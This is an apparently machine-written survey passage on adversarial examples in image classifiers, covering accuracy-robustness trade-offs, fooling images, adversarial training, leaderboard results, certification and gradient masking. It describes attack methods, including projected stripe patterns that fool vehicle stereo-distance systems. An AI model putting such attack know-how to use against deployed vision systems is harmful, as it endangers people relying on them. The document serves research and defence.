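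Let d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 features has the same mean, 0.03 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with a max-norm budget of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature when the label is +1 and add 0.06 when it is −1. This moves each feature's mean from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The mean of their average is now three of the average's standard deviations on the wrong side, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. Each feature has moved by 6% of its standard deviation, which would be very hard to notice in any single feature.

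| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The last row shows the best any classifier can do on ordinary inputs from this source, even with unlimited training data, so more data would not make an ordinary classifier robust here. The strong feature is robust because changing its sign takes a shift of more than 1, about 17 times the attacker's budget.

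Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for every possible classifier on this task. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ (here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation), its robust accuracy against a max-norm budget of at least 2η is at most

p/(1 − p) × δ.

For p = 0.95 this is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

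The factor of 19 comes from inputs where the strong and weak features indicate different classes. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class, so the classifier has to rely on the strong feature to answer correctly. But the features also conflict in the 5% of ordinary inputs where the strong feature is wrong, and there the classifier should rely on the weak features. Because it cannot distinguish the two situations, it has to treat them the same way. Relying on the strong feature in both gives the right answer for 95% of attacked inputs and the wrong answer for 5% of ordinary ones, so each percentage point of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by at least one nineteenth of a point.

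The argument depends on what counts as the right answer after the attack. In ordinary data, an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.03 belongs to class −1 with odds of about 3.5 million to one, so "−1" is the sensible answer going by the data alone. It is a mistake only because Tsipras and colleagues keep the original label, just as a person would still call a slightly altered picture of a cat a cat.

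Photographs may not resemble this task. If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time, the bound would not limit the robust accuracy of a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that the patterns they use are very reliable. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle patterns for part of their accuracy.

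*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool, which is consistent with a trade-off. According to its fitted curve, the max-norm perturbation that fools a network with 80% accuracy is about half as large as the one that fools a network with 70% accuracy. But the networks also differed in design, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself was the cause.

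### Confident labels for pictures of nothing

Robust accuracy only covers pictures close to a real photograph. Nearly all possible pictures are far from any photograph, but a classifier labels those too.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that a network would label with high confidence, without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly made random changes to a collection of pictures and kept the highest-scoring picture for each class. The algorithm needed the network's output but not its gradient.

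On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced images for all ten digits that looked like static but that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. The same network misclassified only 0.94% of real test digits. Changing pixels independently was less effective against a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though for 45 classes the program found static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

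The researchers then let the program evolve small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. This raised the median confidence to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to that for real photographs. Most of the pictures were abstract patterns that a person wouldn't recognise, but many made some sense to someone who knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. In many pictures, removing some of the repeated elements lowered the confidence slightly. A real photograph would not contain dozens of copies of the same part, so the network was apparently responding to the parts more than to how they fit together.

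Some of these patterns also worked on other networks. A second network with the same design gave the same label to about 64% of the ImageNet pictures, and a network with a different design gave it to about 20%. This suggests that many of the patterns are really associated with their classes, like the perturbations in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the pictures by how a classifier learns to divide the space of pictures among the classes. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that the training pictures occupy, so a point deep inside that region can get a very high score even if it is far from every real example. The softmax score only compares the classes with one another. A 99% score for "cat" means that the evidence for "cat" was far stronger than for the other classes, which can be true of a picture that contains no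 animal.

Adding a class for such pictures didn't solve the problem on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with the evolved pictures labelled as fooling images, evolved new pictures against it, and repeated this for 15 rounds. By the end, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but the program could still produce new pictures that fooled the network with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network had partly learned to detect the generator's style, since it also assigned the extra class to 45 of 70 evolved pictures that people could recognise.

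Goodfellow and colleagues found that a search is often unnecessary. They gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They then replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the probabilities no longer had to add up to 100%. The error rate was still 68%, so the softmax is only part of the reason. A linear classifier made the error on 59.8% of the samples, and a radial-basis network never made it.

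This noise is an extreme test, since about two thirds of its values fall outside the range that pixels can take. A nearly linear network also tends to give larger outputs for longer inputs, so we should expect high confidence. The network's errors were very uneven, with 45.3% labelled "5" and none labelled "8". Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on the noise without losing accuracy on digits, but a single gradient step from the noise fooled it again.

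### How much of picture space does a network accept?

In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how far these regions extend. They call the set of all legal pictures that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90% the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample from it, their program fills a picture with uniform random noise, follows the gradient to raise the probability of the class, clips the values to the legal range, and stops when the probability exceeds 90%.

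They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ along the main directions of variation:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio equals k. With variances of 1 and 0.1 in two directions, the ratio is 1.2, because the second direction adds little. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In 20 dimensions the second neighbour is typically about 3.5% further away than the first, while in 500 dimensions the difference is about 0.14%. This method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples.

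| Pictures | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by the standard network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The gap is larger for bigger pictures. A standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for the real pictures of a class. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, gave similar results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. The accepted pictures looked like noise in both cases.

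Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because the set of inputs a model accepts extends in nearly every direction. Such a set comes close to almost every picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into it. In their simple model, the accepted set is an ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the average squared distance between two random pictures is 512. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid extends in only a few dimensions, and about 50 if it extends in all of them.

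The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks accept lower-dimensional sets, and across 18 CIFAR-10 networks the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. But a network could pass the robust test and still be far from meeting the outside criterion. One network had a robust accuracy of 71.07%, yet most of the pictures it accepted with over 90% confidence were unrecognisable. The exceptions were in the classes with the lowest dimensions, where some samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. At a robust accuracy of 43.21%, the samples for every class looked like noise.

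### Does the dimension come from the starting noise?

The measured dimension of 3,060 is almost entirely that of the noise the samples start as, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A million samples of unchanged noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the number of samples is finite. For standard networks, the search hardly moves the picture before it reaches 90%, so the samples are still nearly the same noise.

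The participation ratio also measures how widely the samples are scattered, not how much space the accepted set fills. A million isolated points scattered at random through the cube would have the same ratio. The strict mathematical dimension of the accepted set can't distinguish these networks. Their outputs change continuously with the pixels, so any picture inside the limits that scores above 90% is surrounded by a small region of others that also do. That region has all 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust.

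For every class, almost any random picture is close to one that a standard network accepts as a member of that class. The distances were slightly shorter when Salvatore and colleagues started from natural pictures of other classes instead of noise.

An earlier method starts from a training picture of another class instead of from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) ran a search that could change the picture only along a limited number of random directions. Such a search will almost always miss an accepted set that has few dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach a probability of 50% for each class. By this measure, every class's accepted set has an effective dimension of more than 3,000, which supports the claim that accepted sets are very large.

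Fort and colleagues' experiments also complicate the proposed link between dimension and robustness. Better networks generally had higher-dimensional sets. The dimension rose with more training pictures and wider layers, and fell when the labels were random. Networks with higher-dimensional sets were also more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of corruption. The study used mostly ordinary networks and didn't test them against adversarial perturbations, so its results don't contradict those of 2026. But they show that a lower dimension isn't a sign of a more reliable network in general.

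### Does the correlation show cause?

Part of the correlation across the 18 networks may come from using a fixed threshold of 90%. Standard networks often give correctly labelled test pictures a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically give 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore includes most ordinary pictures of a class for a standard network, but only pictures that score far higher than a typical real example for a robust one. This stricter selection could make the robust networks' samples more alike, and so lower their dimension, even if the networks otherwise behaved the same. Setting the threshold at each network's own typical confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

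Robustness could also cause low dimension, rather than the other way around. A robust network's answers change slowly as a picture changes, so the search has to move further from the starting noise before the score passes 90%. The further it moves, the more the network's gradient shapes the sample and the less of the original noise remains. The ellipsoid model doesn't show which causes which, because it assumes a shape for the accepted set and only calculates the resulting distance.

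None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional accepted sets. Reducing the dimension directly and then measuring robust accuracy would give much stronger evidence than the correlation. Salvatore and colleagues describe low dimension as a likely prerequisite for robustness, which is a weaker claim than saying that lowering the dimension would be enough.

### The norm budget is a stand-in too

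Robust accuracy involves a second substitution. The test limits the size of a change, as measured by a norm, instead of requiring that a person see no relevant difference. A network can pass this test and still fail the criterion, because some small changes within the limit alter what a picture shows.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied pictures whose content changes while the network's answer stays the same. The researchers built a reversible network, which converts a picture into an equally long list of numbers and can convert any such list back into a picture. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits, or scores, for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked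 like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

This network had an error rate of 29.5%, about the same as common designs. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, although its logits matched only approximately. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. They didn't limit the size of the changes to the pictures, so their results don't show whether the problem occurs within a norm budget.

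Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

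At a max-norm budget of 0.3, the program's changes altered the label people gave to 21% of the digits, and the hand-made changes did so for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. These budgets are large, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and at 0.4 a black pixel and a white one can end up only 0.2 apart. But researchers had used budgets of this size on MNIST to measure progress.

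One network came with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy at 0.4 was at least 87%. On the 100 digits altered by the program at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, they matched people's labels 12% of the time, which is close to guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is no longer right for these digits.

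Training for robustness made this problem worse. The program altered digits within a budget of 0.4. When people gave an altered digit a new label, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time, and a network trained on PGD perturbations of up to 0.3 agreed 16% of the time. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reported that networks trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the correct label. The samples were small, but Tramèr and colleagues saw the same trend when they varied the training budget, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

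A network can pass the robust test in this way because the dataset leaves out the difficult cases. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so few lie near the point where one digit becomes another. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels as a possible example. This number should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well on MNIST. A change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't reverse this pattern, which is more robust than the label itself.

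Choosing a better norm would not solve the problem in general. Suppose a measure of distance always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every picture correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

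For photographs, the L2 norm is clearly far from such a measure. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible. No single L2 budget can separate the two changes, because a network whose answer stays the same for every change within a distance of 19 will also give the same answer for the pineapple. The usual max-norm budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an L2 distance of at most about 6, so this conflict matters less at current settings. It would matter more if researchers made networks robust to larger perturbations.

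A norm budget also leaves out large changes that a person would notice but consider irrelevant. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of systems that estimate distance with two cameras side by side. These systems find the same point on an object in both images and measure how far it has shifted. If the object has regular stripes, each stripe looks like its neighbours, and the system can match the wrong stripes.

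The researchers projected a simple checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system then underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A person would see the pattern at once and not think the vehicle had moved. The outside criterion here is the true distance, and no limit on pixel changes can specify which patterns leave that distance unchanged.

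The team found the same weakness in conventional algorithms and in AI models, so it doesn't depend on how a network was trained. It doesn't require an attacker either, since such patterns also occur naturally, for instance on fences, according to Sara Rampazzi, who led the research. The announcement gives no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is on real roads. For the conventional algorithms, the team changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. They changed the AI models themselves instead of adding more examples of stripes to the training data.

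## Can training close the gap?

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to withstand the worst small change to a training picture, so the direct remedy is to train it on pictures changed in that way. The results also test the explanations of fragility. Leftover random weights and overfitted boundaries don't help on new pictures, so removing them shouldn't reduce accuracy. Removing non-robust features should reduce it somewhat, because those features are real evidence about the label. If high dimension made fragility unavoidable for changes of the usual size, no training method would help much.

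### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training picture with the highest loss within the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the search for an adversarial example, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. On CIFAR-10 they alternate between the two as follows:

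1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and give each a random starting perturbation within the budget of 8/255.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD, of 2/255 each, to raise the loss.
3. Keep the perturbed pictures fixed and shift the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on them.
4. Discard the perturbations and repeat with the next batch and the new weights.

The search for adversarial examples has to start again each time the weights change, because the network then has new weak points. With these searches, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

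Every perturbed picture keeps its original label during training. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to requesting labels for new pictures from a labeller who copies the label of a nearby picture. The copied label stays correct as long as the largest allowed perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows.

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a maxout network on MNIST with a simple form of adversarial training, which gave equal weight to the loss on the original digits and the loss after one fast-gradient-sign step of 0.25. The error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its mistakes fell from 97.6% to 81.4%, which is still high. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection.

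The network also made fewer mistakes on ordinary digits. Its average error rate over five runs was 0.78%, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD, which searches for a perturbation over several smaller steps. A network can learn to resist one-step perturbations and still fail against a longer search, so training the network to minimize the loss on perturbed inputs is useful only if the search gets reasonably close to the perturbation that maximizes that loss.

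### What the linear case predicts

For logistic regression, the inner maximum has an exact solution. With labels y of +1 and −1, weights w and an offset b, Goodfellow and colleagues' training loss is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The term y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. The worst perturbation reduces it by ε‖w‖₁, and ordinary training uses the same formula without that term.

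Suppose the pixels vary independently within each class, and pixel i averages +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. A weight of size 1 with the right sign then adds μᵢ to the average margin, and the attack subtracts ε. With ε = 0.1, a pixel with μᵢ = 0.3 still adds 0.2, but a pixel with μᵢ = 0.05 reduces the margin by 0.05. The best weight for the weaker pixel is therefore exactly zero, even if thousands of such pixels would together identify the class almost perfectly on unmodified pictures.

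So the weights should concentrate where the classes differ visibly, and clean accuracy should fall if the faint differences were useful. Training on this loss should also do little to protect against perturbations larger than ε, because once the margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁ by 5, the loss is below 0.01 and can barely fall further.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights never switches off in this way. When they applied one to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network got stuck with an error rate above 5% on its training digits. But adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25.

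### What robust training changes

Deep networks show much the same changes. The first-layer weights of Goodfellow and colleagues' network became more localised and easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks follow the outlines of objects in a picture, while those of ordinary networks look like noise to a person. This fits the feature account, because a network that has stopped using faint patterns should respond mostly to visible ones. It is weaker evidence against the other explanations, because removing leftover random weights would also make the gradients look less like noise.

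The datasets differ more in how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. *VanillaBench* compared robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. About half the comparisons used an approximate match for the design. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points, based on just ten robust networks.

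A loss of this size suggests that the networks stopped using patterns that had made them more accurate. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, which restricts the attacker more, accuracy fell by an average of only 3.5 points. This also fits the linear calculation, in which a smaller ε leaves more of the faint evidence usable. Accuracy didn't fall on MNIST, probably because the visible strokes are enough to identify nearly every digit.

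The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task can't explain all of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of leading robust networks has risen from about 87% to nearly 94% since 2017, and their robust accuracy has risen too. Larger networks and far more training pictures recovered much of the earlier loss.

Adversarial training also doesn't protect a network against every kind of change to a picture, and it can make some changes harder to handle. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three networks trained to resist max-norm perturbations were between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Fog may be an exception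 because it reduces contrast across the whole picture, which weakens the visible differences that a robust network relies on.

Awad and colleagues' networks, trained on perturbations of 2/255, also had little protection against larger ones of 16/255 made using other robust networks. Even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined gave confident labels to unrecognisable pictures that were far from any photograph. These failures make more sense if training changes which patterns a network uses near its training pictures than if it teaches the network what the objects are.

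### The best results so far

The table shows results from RobustBench's public tables. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, both in the max norm.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
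| ImageNet, early robust network (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, best entry (first posted December 2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard is from Bartoldson and colleagues' study. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026, and *VanillaBench* noted in July that no network on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. Researchers have to submit their networks to be ranked, so a better one may exist that isn't listed.

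One stronger ImageNet result is missing from the table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of pictures. The network's robust accuracy was 11.4 points above the previous max-norm record and 14.2 points above the previous L2 record. If the previous max-norm record was the 59.56% that RobustBench lists for a 2023 network, the new one is about 71%.

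Trained networks can classify 74% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly even under the strongest standard searches for adversarial examples, so it is unlikely that high dimension alone explains the fragility of ordinary networks. The theorems could still limit what is possible for the remaining pictures.

### How far would scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much of the remaining gap larger networks and more data could close. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million CIFAR-10-like pictures from image generators. They also varied the quality of the generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

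loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E both depend on the quality of the pictures. Better pictures lower E and make additional data more useful.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model. Most of the difference probably comes from convolutional layers, which reuse each weight at many positions in the picture, and some from the ten-step attack. According to the formula, the loss is lowest for a given amount of computing when N grows in proportion to the 0.48th power of the computing and D in proportion to the 0.52nd power. With ten times the computing, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times larger and the dataset about 3.3 times larger.

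Earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing as the previous leading method to train a network with less than a third as many weights, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run used 500 million training samples and over 10²¹ operations, and reached 73.71%.

The long-term forecast is that even with perfect training pictures, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. This is roughly a billion times the computing used for the record network, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since the largest run used to fit the formula needed only about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. It also assumes the same training method and type of network. Still, the slow improvement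 suggests that more computing alone will not solve the problem.

More data helps, which suggests that part of the fragility comes from having too few training pictures. This fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that input gradients shrink on training pictures while growing on test pictures.

### Would people do better?

To find out why accuracy might stop near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 perturbed pictures that their best network got wrong. The three were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, would reach 85.31% on the same assumption.

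The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted what a person could see. For 39% of these, the network gave the same wrong class as most of the people. Most of the others were too ambiguous to show any class clearly. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimate for people 96.46%.

To score 100% on the benchmark, a network would have to keep answering "horse" for pictures in which people no longer see a horse. Human judgment and the robustness test conflict on those pictures, as they did in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with digits. Bartoldson and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training also create such invalid pictures. If so, the network is learning from some wrong labels.

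The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people were part of the research team, and some of the pictures were hard to classify even before they were perturbed. The team's error rate on the clean versions was about a third of its rate on the perturbed ones. The attack also targeted only one robust network. Attacking a different network would produce different perturbed pictures, and perturbations made using ordinary networks rarely change what people see. The study shows that some errors at 8/255 are caused by the benchmark, but it doesn't establish a fixed ceiling for CIFAR-10.

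### What a guarantee costs

All these robust accuracies come from searches, so they can only overestimate the true values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses randomised smoothing, a method that gives a lower bound instead. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the network gives most often. If that class wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the guaranteed distance is 0.5. The guarantee holds because a small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the share of copies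 given each class can't change much.

The certificate guarantees only that the vote's answer stays the same. That answer may still be incorrect, and the guarantee doesn't cover the original network's answer on a single picture. Since a program can only estimate p from a sample, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong. Certifying one picture can take 100,000 runs of the network, and the noise hides detail that would help to classify it. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 distance of 0.5. That distance allows a change of only a third of one brightness level if every value in the picture changes by the same amount.

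Other methods prove robustness in the max norm directly. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the leading robust networks.

### When the robustness score misleads

Researchers choose among defences by measured robust accuracy, but a defence can raise this score without making adversarial examples rarer. It can just make them harder for the usual searches to find. If it does this by making the gradient less useful to those searches, it is called gradient masking.

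*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients. It may include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it may use a chain of calculations so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. The researchers examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was not among the seven.

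One of their methods, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with operations that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the network unchanged to get its answer, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact but often good enough to find adversarial examples.

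RobustBench's entry rules reflect this experience. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and don't run an optimisation loop, with exceptions for defences that have a provable guarantee. The rules haven't prevented every mistake. In 2024 a defence called MeanSparse appeared to set a new CIFAR-10 record of 75.28%. It adds an operation to an adversarially trained network that replaces an internal feature with its average whenever the two differ only slightly. Within that range the operation's output is constant, so its gradient is zero.

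The table compares three networks before and after adding MeanSparse, and includes an earlier defence that added a block based on differential equations. The figures come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards.

| Defence and dataset | Without the addition | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
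| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to improve robustness by one to five points, but the improvement disappeared under a better attack. For MeanSparse, the better attack used BPDA. For the differential-equation block, transferring perturbations computed on the original network was enough. The corrected figures are slightly lower than those for the unmodified networks, but this doesn't show that the additions reduced robustness, because the unmodified networks weren't tested against the same extra attacks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still ranked MeanSparse first, with the uncorrected figure of 75.28%.

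An attacker with full access to a defended network should do at least as well as one without it, so it is a warning sign when perturbations computed on another network do more damage than those computed on the defended network itself. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 results include a mild case. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of digits when the perturbations were computed on the original maxout network, and 17.9% when they were computed on the adversarially trained network itself.

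Adversarial training can also mask gradients when it goes wrong. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used version with separate terms for clean accuracy and robustness, does this under some settings. More searching can also lower an existing estimate of robust accuracy. The network that AutoAttack had reduced to 18.50% in Croce and Hein's comparison now has a listed robust accuracy of 7.40%, after 30 runs of Square Attack and one run of a gradient search.

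A recent experiment shows how easily a failed attack can be mistaken for robustness. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures by inserting pixels of constant value between the real ones. The network's clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. When the researchers reset the inserted pixels to their original value after each attack, accuracy rose to 86.25%, so the attack had worked mainly through pixels that never varied during training. This supports Melamed and colleagues' account, in which training leaves a network's response uncontrolled in directions in which the data don't vary.

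The attacks didn't take the reset into account, so the 86.25% is not a robust accuracy. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the real pixels. The results hint at this problem, because accuracy after the reset was lower against a simple ten-step attack (60.02%) than against AutoAttack, a much stronger search. The figures mostly show how much of each perturbation went into the inserted pixels. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a way to study the network, not as an unbeatable defence.

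### Does a flat loss make a network robust?

Some researchers have looked for signs of robustness in the shape of the loss. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss, and *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) connected such minima with better robust accuracy on new pictures. The connection between weights and inputs is easiest to see in the last layer, where a logit is the dot product of weights and activations. Raising every weight by 1% has exactly the same effect there as raising every activation by 1%, so if the loss barely changes in the first case, it barely changes in the second.

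Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, made this argument precise. They derived a formula for flatness in the network's penultimate layer and used it to calculate a limit on how much the loss can vary around an input. They showed that this protection is only local, and that for the network to stay robust over a larger distance, the loss has to curve sharply away from the region that contains the data. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

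The link between curvature and confidence follows from the loss. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.001 when p is either 99.9% or 0.1%. Low curvature can therefore mean that the network is almost certain of the right answer or almost certain of the wrong one.

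A network can't be flat everywhere. As *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, its output has to change at a decision boundary to tell two classes apart. The local result also fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat minima, removed many adversarial bugs but left the features as fragile as before.

### Harder problems, harder tests

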